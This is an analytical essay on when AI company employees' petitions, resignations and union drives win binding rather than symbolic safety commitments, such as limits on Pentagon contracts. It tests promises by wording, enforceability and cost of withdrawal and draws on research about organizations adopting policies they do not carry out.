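# When Employee Pressure Produces Real or Symbolic AI Safety Commitments

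## What do AI employees ask for, and what makes a company's promise binding?

Employee pressure is any attempt by staff to change their company's policy, through petitions, refusals to work, resignations, leaks, lawsuits or union bargaining. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), much of it has concerned military customers and the safety of the models, and the results have been uneven. In April 2018, for example, about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense (Pentagon) program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google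 signed a contract for such work the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

In 2018 Google published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Its 2026 contract with the Pentagon includes a sentence against autonomous weapons, but lawyers doubt that the sentence obliges the Pentagon to do anything. The number of promises employees extract is therefore a poor measure of what they have won.

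### What employees ask for

AI employees' demands fall into four groups. The first is limits on products, meaning what a system may do or what anyone may do with it. Google staff opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, on these grounds in August 2018. In early 2026, hundreds of employees of Google and of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was then in a standoff with the Pentagon over the same two uses.

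Limits on customers are blunter than limits on use, since they exclude a buyer whatever the buyer intends. The Google petitioners of April 2026 wanted the company to refuse all classified work. The organizers said Google had proposed contract language against surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they considered it technically unenforceable because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on its AI systems (Citizen Digital's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* has their reasoning). A limit on customers is easier to check because it requires knowing only who the customers are, while a limit on use works only if somebody can monitor the use.

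The newest demands are for limits on developing dangerous models, and employees have often addressed them to someone other than their employer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Company leaders signed too, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers said they went to the government because competition puts each company under pressure not to slow down alone. Some of the worry is still about employees' own companies. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* to describe staff who doubt that their companies can safely release what they have already built.

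Employees also ask for procedural concessions, which change their rights or the company's process but not its products or customers. The model case is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI. The signers wanted companies to drop nondisparagement clauses (contract terms that forbid current or former employees to criticize the company) where the criticism concerns risk. They also wanted an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, a culture that tolerates open criticism, and no retaliation against people who disclose confidential risk information after other routes have failed. They argued that outsiders know too little to hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements silence the few people who do know. If they are right, a procedural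 concession can determine whether anyone finds out that a company has broken another promise.

### How they press for it

Belfield starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, trying to change a bad situation, and exit, leaving it. Employees can use voice inside the company or in public, and AI employees have also used the courts and collective bargaining.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used most of these in his dispute with Google, where he spent two months trying to stop the 2026 contract. His account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), covers talks with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, a direct message to the chief executive, and a policy that he drafted and that, he says, went unevaluated. Dean signed an amicus brief (a court filing by someone who is not a party to the case) in support of Anthropic. When Google signed the contract,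 Turner criticized it publicly, and he later resigned. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, also resigned, in her case over the company's military contracts, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Press coverage makes a resignation like hers a form of public voice as well as exit.

Collective bargaining is the only method that aims from the start at a signed agreement with employees. DeepMind's London office, which has about 1,200 people, was due to vote in early December 2026 on whether to unionize. The organizers want a collective agreement that lets members refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

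All five means depend on leverage, the damage that employees can credibly threaten to do to a company that ignores them. Belfield takes a similar definition of bargaining power from labor economics and adds a second part, the ability to withstand one's own losses if no agreement is reached. A petition by itself causes a company some embarrassment, but it does more damage when management reads it as a list of people who might quit.

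### Five tests for a promise

A commitment is binding if it states what it rules out, if someone other than the executives who made it can check and enforce it, and if the company would face serious consequences for withdrawing it. A symbolic commitment, which critics call "performative," answers criticism but leaves conduct unchanged. Some promises are neither, because a company may keep a promise that nobody could have forced it to keep. To classify a promise, we can ask whether it meets each condition for a binding commitment and whether the company's conduct changed.

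An invented example makes them concrete. A developer sells a language model to a defense ministry. Its employees want a ban on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The company could write that ban in four ways:

1. A published principle. The company's website carries the sentence "We will not build AI for autonomous weapons."
2. A "should not" clause. The contract reads "The parties agree that the ministry should not use the model in autonomous weapons."
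3. A "shall not" clause with audit and termination rights. The contract reads "The ministry shall not use the model to select or attack a target unless an officer approves that attack." An independent auditor may inspect the logs, and the developer may suspend the service or end the contract after a breach.
4. A technical control. The model runs on the developer's own servers, where a second program screens requests and blocks targeting work, and the developer's staff can cut the connection.

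What a promise rules out depends on its wording. The published principle leaves "build" undefined, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to a weapons maker can claim it built no weapon. The "should not" clause names the use but still permits it. In American government contracting, "shall" imposes a duty, while "should" states an expectation that a party may depart from when circumstances don't suit it. Google's 2026 contract uses "should not" wording, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that a use contrary to it would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract.

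"Shall not" is better wording, but a single adverb can weaken it. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement in March 2026 so that its system "shall not be intentionally used" to surveil Americans. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that "intentionally" may leave out surveillance that is a by-product of a broader task. Turner's draft policy, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, defines its terms much more tightly. A system that recommends targets too fast for a person to judge each one fails his standard, even if a person formally approves them. A technical control blocks whatever its screening program recognizes, which may be more or less than intended.

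Nobody outside the executive suite can enforce the principle, and nobody at all can enforce the "should not" clause, because no use counts as a breach of it. The "shall not" clause gives the developer real rights, but they are slow to enforce. Under an ordinary US federal contract, Tillipman explains, a company in a dispute must usually keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. Many AI deals seem to use a looser kind of agreement, in which the only remedies are those the parties negotiated. The developer can terminate only after the forbidden use has happened, and may not be able to terminate at all. Tillipman cites a report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

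Only the technical control stops the use before it occurs, and Tillipman allows that it may be the most meaningful protection on paper. But she questions what happens when it conflicts with "all lawful use" terms, which let a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. A Pentagon strategy memo from January 2026 already includes an instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. A control that the developer runs also restrains only the customer, because the developer's executives, who made the promise, can switch it off.

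**Who can check it?** Employees or reporters may learn of a contract that violates a published principle, unless the contract is secret. Classified work often runs on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so the developer itself cannot see what happens there. In April 2026, the Google petitioners argued that trust would be the only guardrail on such networks (The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarizes the letter). An auditor solves the problem only with a security clearance and logs to read. Turner's solution was to keep targeting and profiling work off air-gapped networks. He also gave any employee assigned to a government deployment the right to ask whether it complied with the policy, and to decline the work if leadership had overridden a finding that it did not. The technical control lets the developer see a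 great deal, but everyone else has to trust the developer's account.

Some commitments are easier to withdraw than others. A company can drop a published principle by editing a web page, with perhaps some bad press. Amending a contract requires the ministry's agreement, but the ministry will readily give it, and the employees who wanted the clause have no say. If the contract is secret, they may never hear of the change. Turner designed his policy with Google's deleted principles in mind. To dissolve the review body at its center, the company would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance. A technical control is strong while in use, but the company can remove it by changing settings without anyone outside noticing.

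Judging whether a promise changed a company's conduct requires evidence of what the company did afterwards and some idea of what it would have done anyway, because the promise's wording cannot settle the question. A published principle can pass this test. Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, four months after it published its 2018 principles. A tightly drafted ban can fail the test if it forbids something that no one can yet do. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in 2026 that models like Gemini were too slow and too large to run inside a drone, so a promise to keep them out of drones would not have changed what Google did that year.

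| Form of the ban | Rules out a defined use | Others can enforce it | Others can check it | Costly to withdraw | Changes conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published principle | No | No | Sometimes | No | While executives honor it |
| "Should not" clause | No | No | Not on a closed network | No | Only if the customer chooses |
| "Shall not" clause with audit and termination | Yes, if well defined | Yes, but late | Yes | Somewhat | Probably |
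| Technical control | Roughly | Against the customer only | No | No | Yes, while it runs |

None of the four passes every test. The obvious fix is to combine the audited clause with the technical control, which is close to what Turner proposed. But even his review body could not block a contract. It could only issue findings and report to staff each year how often leadership had overruled them. He chose to rely on embarrassment because he expected Google's lawyers and sales staff to resist anything stronger.

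### Symbolic from the start, or withdrawn later

A promise with no force today may never have had any, or may have lost it. The "should not" clause on a closed network is symbolic from the day both parties sign. Google's 2018 pledge was real at first, in the sense that the company turned work away, but Google later withdrew it.

Anthropic may be a second case of withdrawal. Its published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt, and critics regard version 3.0 as much weaker than earlier versions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, explained that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense to the company while competitors were "blazing ahead". Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* quotes his remark as proof that voluntary promises do not last.

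Withdrawing a promise does not by itself show that a company never meant it. That conclusion needs support from what the company did while the promise stood, and the record for Google in 2018 suggests that it did mean its pledge. Sincere and symbolic promises also need different remedies. A symbolic promise usually fails because it rules out nothing or because nobody can enforce it, and better drafting would help. A better definition of a weapon would not have saved Google's pledge, because the company could delete the pledge with almost no consequences.

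### Force and merit

The five tests measure only how binding a commitment is, and a binding commitment can still be unwise. Without exceptions, the "shall not" clause in the example would stop a ship's defenses from firing on an incoming missile until an officer approved. Turner exempted defenses against munitions to allow such uses. The developer's power to cut off the service raises a harder problem. It scores well on enforcement, but the Pentagon wanted to avoid it above all because a company might use it during an operation.

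Tillipman objects to relying on contracts because they bind only those who sign them and the public has no part in writing them. She thinks Congress and the courts should decide questions of surveillance and lethal targeting. Tech Policy Press applies the same argument to Anthropic's red lines, which protect Americans only as long as the company's leaders choose to keep them. Employees who disagree reply that Congress has not acted. Turner's policy reflects this reply by allowing the company to retire the standards once Congress passes substantial legislation on these uses.

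## Why do organizations adopt policies that they do not carry out?

Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does "decoupling." They developed the idea in the 1970s by studying schools and later applied it to civil rights offices, share buybacks and corporate ethics programs. Symbolic AI pledges are another example, and the older research helps explain why executives may make them without intending to deceive anyone. It also helps explain why companies sometimes start to follow policies they adopted for show, a change known as "recoupling."

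### Looking legitimate

Researchers who watched organizations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and that managers left decisions unimplemented. Citing such findings, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that there was poor evidence for what most theorists had once assumed, that organizations have departments, rules and programs because these coordinate work efficiently. If formal structure does so little to coordinate work, something else must explain why organizations keep adding to it.

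Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt policies they do not carry out because the policies give them legitimacy. People share ideas about what a proper hospital, university or company has, and an organization that fits those ideas gets money and trust whether or not its structures work. One that doesn't looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths, meaning that people accept them without checking the results. For example, a sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and whether the treatment helps matters less.

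An organization that tries to follow such a policy to the letter runs into trouble, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different audiences want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan considered four ways out and found a problem with each. If the organization refuses the policy, it loses support. If it follows the policy rigidly and cuts off outside dealings to do so, it cannot function. If it admits that the policy doesn't fit the work, it destroys the legitimacy that the policy was supposed to bring. If it promises reform, it concedes that the present arrangement is wrong.

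Decoupling avoids these problems. The organization keeps the policy, lets people work as the job seems to require, and avoids comparing the two. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals make treating patients their goal, rather than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan therefore predict that these organizations will keep inspection to a minimum, both by their own managers and by outsiders. (One of the five tests for a promise, who can check it, addresses this.) Outsiders often go along because inspecting an organization signals distrust. Instead of inspecting, everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and do not regard as fraud. Employees who believe in the institution often work hard behind the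 scenes to make things come out right, so a safety policy that changes little can exist alongside sincere safety staff.

Organizations should be most likely to adopt policies for show where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't inspect a high school graduate in the same way, and Meyer and Rowan put research and development units in the same category as schools. An AI developer falls somewhere in between. A customer can quickly tell whether a model writes working code, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer's safety process made the model any safer, so one should expect policies for show in safety.

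In their theoretical article, Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions without testing them. They also had in mind audiences who mostly cannot see an organization's work, whereas employees can. A company whose weapons policy has no effect on its weapons contracts has to keep the confidence of the people who carry out those contracts, which is harder than keeping the public's. It can still manage this if only a few employees know about any one contract, and secrecy rules shrink that group further.

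### Letting the company define compliance

Laws can also produce decoupling if they are vague enough. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not define discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), using a survey of 346 organizations. *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that employers had to work out for themselves what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance. Edelman thought employment law encouraged this because its language is broad, it regulates procedure more than results, and the government enforces it weakly.

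Employers responded by opening equal opportunity offices, writing antidiscrimination rules and setting up grievance procedures. A court or a job applicant can see that an office exists much more easily than whether hiring is fair. At a small liberal arts college that Edelman and colleagues had described a year earlier, the affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements but preserved discretion over hiring and promotion.

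Over time, as many employers came to have such offices, personnel professionals began to regard them as the standard form of compliance, and judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. Employers had thus helped to set the standard by which courts judged them. Edelman and colleagues (1999) traced this process for grievance procedures, and Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) extended the argument to civil rights law as a whole.

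Her 1992 data record when employers created offices and rules, so they cannot show how employers with offices treated applicants. But the mechanism doesn't depend on that, and procedural concessions such as review boards and hotlines are especially open to it because they are easy to point to and hard to evaluate. A law that requires AI developers to write and follow a safety framework has the same weakness if it lets them decide what counts as dangerous.

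### Buybacks that companies announced and did not make

Researchers can measure decoupling across many companies only if the policy states a quantity and there is a public record of what each company did. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) used share buybacks, which meet both conditions. A buyback plan is a written policy, approved by the board, that specifies how many of its own shares a company may buy from investors. It sets no schedule, and the company doesn't have to buy any. In the late 1980s investors were pressing managers to prove that they weren't wasting shareholders' cash, and share prices tended to rise when a company announced a plan.

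Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, up from 148 in the previous five years. In each year after a plan began, companies bought an average of 9 percent of the shares they could still have bought under it. Figures for the same companies' earlier plans suggest that, on average, 57 percent of the shares went unbought.

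Companies that adopt plans may differ from companies that don't, so the study first modeled which companies adopted a plan and then, correcting for that, how much the adopters bought over the following five years. It controlled for cash flow, debt, size, performance, ownership and industry. It tested whether a chief executive's power over the board made a difference, using an index that combined the chief executive's tenure compared with the directors', the share of directors who joined after the chief executive did, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned.

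Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. The effect was statistically significant but small. A one-unit rise in the index of chief executive power, about one standard deviation, lowered yearly purchases by 0.4 percentage points, about a twentieth of the average. Westphal and Zajac describe political factors as strong predictors, which seems too strong a description based on this result alone.

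Connections between boards mattered more. Directors often sit on several boards and carry experience from one company to another. When a company shared directors with others that had bought none of the shares they announced, its own yearly purchases were 2 points lower than when those others had bought all of them. Where the chief executive was one unit more powerful than average, the difference grew to 3.5 points, more than a third of the average. Companies that had earlier adopted an executive incentive plan and granted nothing under it also bought fewer shares. These results suggest that executives learn from other companies and from their own experience that they can adopt a policy without carrying it out, and that those with enough power do so.

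Some of these companies surely had other reasons, such as a cash shortage or a lawsuit. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events should be spread at random across companies, so they can't explain why purchases vary with the chief executive's power. That seems right, but it doesn't show how many plans the companies had no intention of carrying out when their boards approved them, and how many they abandoned later.

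One of the control variables showed that companies bought back fewer of the shares they had announced when pension funds, banks and other institutions owned more of their stock, even though these shareholders are supposed to press managers hardest. The paper suggests that such investors own too much to sell easily and care a good deal about the formal signs of good governance. Employees could end up in the same position. If management knows that staff want a visible sign of commitment and won't leave if they get nothing more, that sign is the easiest thing to give them.

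The timing of adoption also seems to matter. An earlier study of executive incentive plans, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), found that early adopters were more likely to use the plans as intended, while later ones may have wanted the appearance of control over executives. In that research, 54 percent of the plans never led to a grant. By analogy, a safety framework that a developer writes when no competitor has one is better evidence of intent than one written after everyone else has published theirs. This is only an analogy, though, and early adopters can change their minds.

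### When staff follow the policy and it still fails

Everything so far concerns companies that don't do what their policy says. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling. They argue that another kind, means-ends decoupling, has become more common and more important. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

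OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023, and Fortune later reported that the company had not delivered it. This is an example of policy-practice decoupling in AI. An example of means-ends decoupling can arise from the rule that an officer must approve every target an AI system recommends. With the overly fast systems that Turner's draft policy ruled out, officers can approve every target and leave complete logs without exercising the judgment that the rule exists to protect. Similarly, a developer may run every safety test that its framework requires and publish the results, while the tests poorly predict how the model will behave after its public release.

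Bromley and Powell trace the change to growing demands for accountability. As regulators, funders and the public ask for proof, organizations find it harder to ignore their own policies and start to follow them. They can then show that they followed the policies, but nobody knows whether the policies helped. Bromley and Powell expect three consequences: internal structures become more complicated, organizations reform themselves continually, and monitoring diverts resources from their main goals.

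Some of this is recognizable at AI companies, which have built evaluation teams and keep revising their frameworks. But a company honestly learning about a new technology would also revise its policy often, so frequent revision proves little. Bromley and Powell based their claim that means-ends decoupling is now the more common kind on a review of existing research, not a count of cases.

Employees need to make different demands depending on whether a company skips its promised tests or runs tests that don't work. An auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, but will find nothing wrong if it ran them all and the tests were bad. Staff who win an audit clause therefore also need someone to ask whether the audited procedure does any good. The staff themselves may be the best people to ask, since they know what the tests miss.

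In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) studied technology company employees responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found gaps between policies and practices, and between practices and outcomes. Much of the cause was ordinary. Product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies use to reward teams, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships these employees depended on. Such gaps can therefore arise without anyone deciding to ignore an ethics policy. Employees who raised problems despite these obstacles took a personal risk.

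### What closes the gap

Companies under the same pressure can respond differently. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) matched 17 multinational firms by industry and region, in pairs and groups of three, so that firms in each group faced similar demands about social responsibility but had acted on them to different degrees. From 359 interviews inside and outside the firms, they identified two routes to decoupling, or adopting policies without carrying them out. When outsiders knew much less than the firm did, managers deliberately faked implementation if they saw an advantage in it. When outsiders made conflicting demands, managers muddled through, and decoupling could arise unintentionally, depending on how far managers agreed about what was happening around them.

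Exposure is a good remedy for faking, because faking depends on outsiders not knowing that the policy isn't carried out. It helps less with muddling, where the company needs someone with the authority to choose between conflicting demands. Through muddling, an AI company can end up promising its staff no autonomous weapons and promising a defense ministry "all lawful use", with the policy team and the sales team each doing its own job.

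**Executive commitment.** In *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran studied corporate ethics programs using a survey and archival data on large US companies. They argued that outside pressure mostly encourages programs that a company can easily keep separate from daily business, such as a written code. Committed executives may set up such programs too, but they can also create ones that affect daily business. The data generally supported this argument. In a companion paper, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), outside factors had more influence on how much a program covered, and management's commitment had more influence on the kind of control it exercised.

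The University of Delaware's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics* gives an idea of what an easily separated program looks like. It reports survey results from 254 companies in the Fortune lists of the largest industrial and service firms, 98 percent of which had some kind of ethics code or policy. At 137 companies a single officer was responsible for ethics, but more than half of those companies said the officer spent a tenth of his or her time on it or less, and only 19 had an officer who spent more than 90 percent. Slightly more than half of the companies surveyed had a telephone line for questions and complaints, and a quarter of those lines received at most one call a month for every 10,000 employees.

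If a hotline got no calls, there may have been nothing to report or employees may not have trusted it, and the survey can't distinguish the two. It also covers only the companies that chose to answer, which probably took ethics more seriously than those that didn't. *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, the published version of the survey, concludes that the vast majority had opted for the cheaper and possibly more symbolic kind of ethics activity. Measures like these are easy to apply to AI companies. For example, staff who win an ethics officer can ask how many hours a week the job takes.

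**Outside inspection.** Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had formally committed to police themselves actually did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

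Government pressure helps under one condition and hurts under the other because regular inspection works differently from a threat. A facility that volunteers under threat may be seeking leniency, while one that volunteers freely has its own motive, which regular inspection then sustains. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The finding about competitors is particularly relevant to AI, since Kaplan would have had a weaker argument for loosening Anthropic's framework if inspectors had been watching the company's rivals too.

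Short and Toffel's study of threats from regulators should also make employees cautious about promises that companies make under duress. A petition backed by resignations is an explicit threat, and a company may be less likely to keep a promise made to end it than the same promise made freely. Unlike regulators, however, employees remain inside the company afterwards and can see whether it keeps the promise.

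András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes how new staff put a symbolic policy into practice. Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal, rule-based budgeting method because outsiders expected one. The older officials kept allocating money by their own judgment and used the method to hide this. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who knew how to operate the method. These recruits believed in it, and as their numbers and influence grew, they began to use it for the real decisions.

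One agency is weak evidence for a general rule, and budgeting is a practice that a few trained people can change by themselves. Still, AI employees could use the same mechanism. A company that hires safety researchers partly for its reputation has also hired people who will try to get its safety policy carried out. When employees who believe in the policy resign in protest, the company loses the people most likely to enforce it from inside, so a resignation can draw strong publicity and still make it easier for the company to operate without the policy.

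### Whether an empty promise is better than none

Some scholars think that a promise made for show can do good even before anyone carries it out. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the environmental and social risks of large projects they finance. Banks could join to improve their reputation and change little. But joining meant talking about the standard in public, which let critics hold them to it. They argue that banks could become trapped by their own statements and gradually commit to a standard they had adopted for show.

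Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (CSR is corporate social responsibility) that some distance between words and deeds is a normal part of improving, because a company that could announce only what it already does could never announce an ideal. They warn that if critics punish every gap as hypocrisy, companies learn to promise less. Their argument is conceptual and they don't test it, but the worry has some force. A company may already follow a practice and refuse to write it down, so that nobody can complain if it stops.

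The main evidence on the other side comes from research on incentive plans. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined more than 400 corporations over ten years. Share prices rose when companies adopted plans to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests, even if the companies never used the plans. Companies that adopted plans for show were then less likely to make other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board, because the plans had satisfied investors and removed the pressure for something better.

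An AI company's published principle can leave its employees worse off. Suppose 3,000 people sign a petition and the company responds with a page of values. Some signers are satisfied and others are tired, so fewer people sign the next petition. The company can also cite the page to argue that no contract clause is necessary.

The two sides studied different audiences. Investors treated the announcement as settling the matter, whereas the banks' critics kept asking questions. Whether an empty promise leads a company to act or relieves the pressure on it probably depends on whether anyone keeps asking, and employees are well placed to do so if they stay organized after the announcement. The theory of entrapment also assumes that companies find it hard to retract a promise. Google's 2018 pledge did constrain the company for a time, but Google later deleted it.

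## When do companies give in to their own employees?

Little of the research on activism inside organizations is about AI. Much of it is about drug companies, hospitals, and employers that extended health insurance to gay couples.

In their 2016 review, *Social Activism in and Around Organizations*, Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta distinguish activists who belong to the organization they want to change from those who don't. Insiders know how the organization makes decisions and whom to approach, but they depend on it for their pay and careers. Outsiders are freer to be disruptive, though they often know less about where disruption would hurt the organization.

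### A campaign that employees won

In 1990 no major US corporation provided health insurance for the partners of its gay and lesbian employees. By early 2004 more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did. Nicole Raeburn's *Working It Out* (2004), a study of Fortune 1000 companies, found that most of the companies that adopted these benefits did so only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees had pressed for them.

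The benefit does well on the five tests. It specifies what the company owes, any employee can check it by filing a claim, and withdrawing it would take insurance away from the company's own staff. But it costs little and doesn't turn away customers, so it is easier to win than a refusal to sell to a defense ministry.

Employees took a risk by forming these groups, and they seem to have watched the chief executive before deciding whether to take it. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014), in *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure*, used political donations to measure how liberal or conservative chief executives were. They found that between 1985 and 2004, employees of major companies were more likely to form these groups under liberal chief executives. A company can tolerate a group without giving it anything, so this finding doesn't show when companies concede. Gupta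 and Briscoe argue in *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism* that a liberal-leaning company is more likely to yield to protesters because its decision makers more readily accept that the company's business is connected to the protesters' complaint.

*Understanding Employee Activism*, a more recent symposium (Kessinger, King and colleagues, 2023), presents work on employees' use of digital communication tools and on what encourages or discourages them from acting, including gender, race and past performance. It too is mainly about when employees act, which researchers understand better than when they win.

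### Dividing the people at the top

*From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) treats a company as a set of factions, while protesters tend to treat it as a single opponent. Its case shows how pressure can work without persuading anyone in charge. In the 1980s, environmentalists, religious conservatives and women's groups in Germany campaigned against genetic engineering. The study followed six drug companies, which made up about 80 percent of the research-intensive part of the industry, from 1980 to 1990. It drew on 295 newspaper articles, company documents, and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

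Some of the largest companies pulled back from biotechnology in Germany, even though the campaign against it failed by the usual measures. Hoechst, an early leader, had a $37 million plant sitting idle in Frankfurt. The activists won no board seats and started no consumer boycott, and the law that parliament passed in 1990 permitted most of what they opposed. Employees didn't take up the cause, and labor leaders saw the activists as a threat to jobs.

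Weber and colleagues explain this through the companies' internal politics. Executives who championed biotechnology began to look like a source of trouble to their peers, so they pushed it less. Scientists felt the hostility at home. A former head of research recalled that some didn't tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticize it. Executives in other divisions, who wanted the money for chemicals, had a new argument against spending it on biotechnology.

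The campaign also made the investments riskier. Activists filed objections and lawsuits against new plants, and approval could take from a few months to four years or more, depending on the place. By one executive's rule of thumb, overspending a drug's development budget by half lowers its total return by 10 percent, while launching it a year late lowers the return by 30 percent. Even executives who rejected everything the activists believed therefore had a financial reason to invest elsewhere.

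Companies that made only drugs mostly carried on with biotechnology because they saw it as their future. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF had chemical businesses to invest in instead. Location may also explain the difference, since the two specialist companies that did well, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, were far from the centers of protest. Schering helps to separate the two explanations. It was in Berlin, where opposition was strong, and it held back from biotechnology while it still owned several chemical businesses. After a change of management in 1989 it began to sell them, and in 1990 it bought two American biotechnology companies, although the protests hadn't gone away.

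A company with many other businesses will probably drop a contested project more readily than one that sees the project as its reason to exist. Google could give up a drone contract and keep selling advertising. A laboratory founded to build advanced AI will resist much harder if its staff ask it to stop.

In the German case, companies also moved work away from the protesters. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, and Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California. Employees who win a restriction could see the same result if a ban on military projects covers one laboratory but leaves out the company's cloud division or its contractors.

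### When management agrees and nothing changes

Employees can win over top management and still not get what they asked for. Starting in July 2003, US rules limited surgical residents, who are doctors in training, to 80 hours a week. Many had been working 100 to 120. For *Operating Room* (2009), Kellogg spent 15 months inside two teaching hospitals that she calls Advent and Bayshore, starting three months before they introduced new programs to prepare for the rule. The hospitals had similar surgical program sizes, organization and accreditation records. Directors at both supported the change and found the staff for it.

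Each hospital created a night team so that interns, the first-year residents, could hand over routine work at the end of the day instead of staying until nine. To do this, an intern had to ask a more senior resident to do paperwork and checks that seniors considered beneath them. Residents and surgeons who liked the old system punished interns who tried to hand over work by gossiping about them and teaching them less in the operating room. Some night residents left the work undone, and senior colleagues blamed the interns.

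Kellogg recorded no handover of routine work at either hospital before the programs began. Once each hospital had settled into a pattern, interns handed over routine work in 91 percent of the 35 shift changes she tracked at Advent and in none of the 30 at Bayshore. Support for the reform can't explain the difference, since Advent had 12 sympathetic senior and chief residents and Bayshore had 11.

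Kellogg traces the difference to where each surgical team met in the late afternoon. At Advent, the whole team, from chief resident to intern, met in a private room, usually with the night resident. In some months the rota happened to produce a team with no opponents of the reform, and those teams used the meeting to work out who would do which task. At Bayshore, teams met in the residents' lounge, where other residents were working at the computers, and some members checked in by phone. In the 149 lunch and call-room conversations Kellogg analyzed, reformers at both hospitals encouraged one another and criticized the old guard but never negotiated a new division of work.

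The study covered only two hospitals, and one person did all the observing. But the rota assigned residents to teams at random, so keener residents did not form the sympathetic teams by choosing to work together. Advent's reformers also attempted the change only on those teams, which suggests the hospital didn't simply have a more open culture. The problem was common, as interns in only a third of general surgery programs kept to the limit in the rule's first year.

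Most AI safety rules require several kinds of employees to cooperate. A researcher can report that a model failed a test, but someone in product management has to delay the launch and someone in sales has to tell the customer. A petition group made up entirely of researchers can build solidarity, but it can't settle who will stop a launch.

### How much leverage do AI employees have?

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, told an interviewer that AI researchers could influence companies by choosing where to work, because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield quotes the remark in his analysis, which uses five factors from labor economics to assess the AI community's bargaining power.

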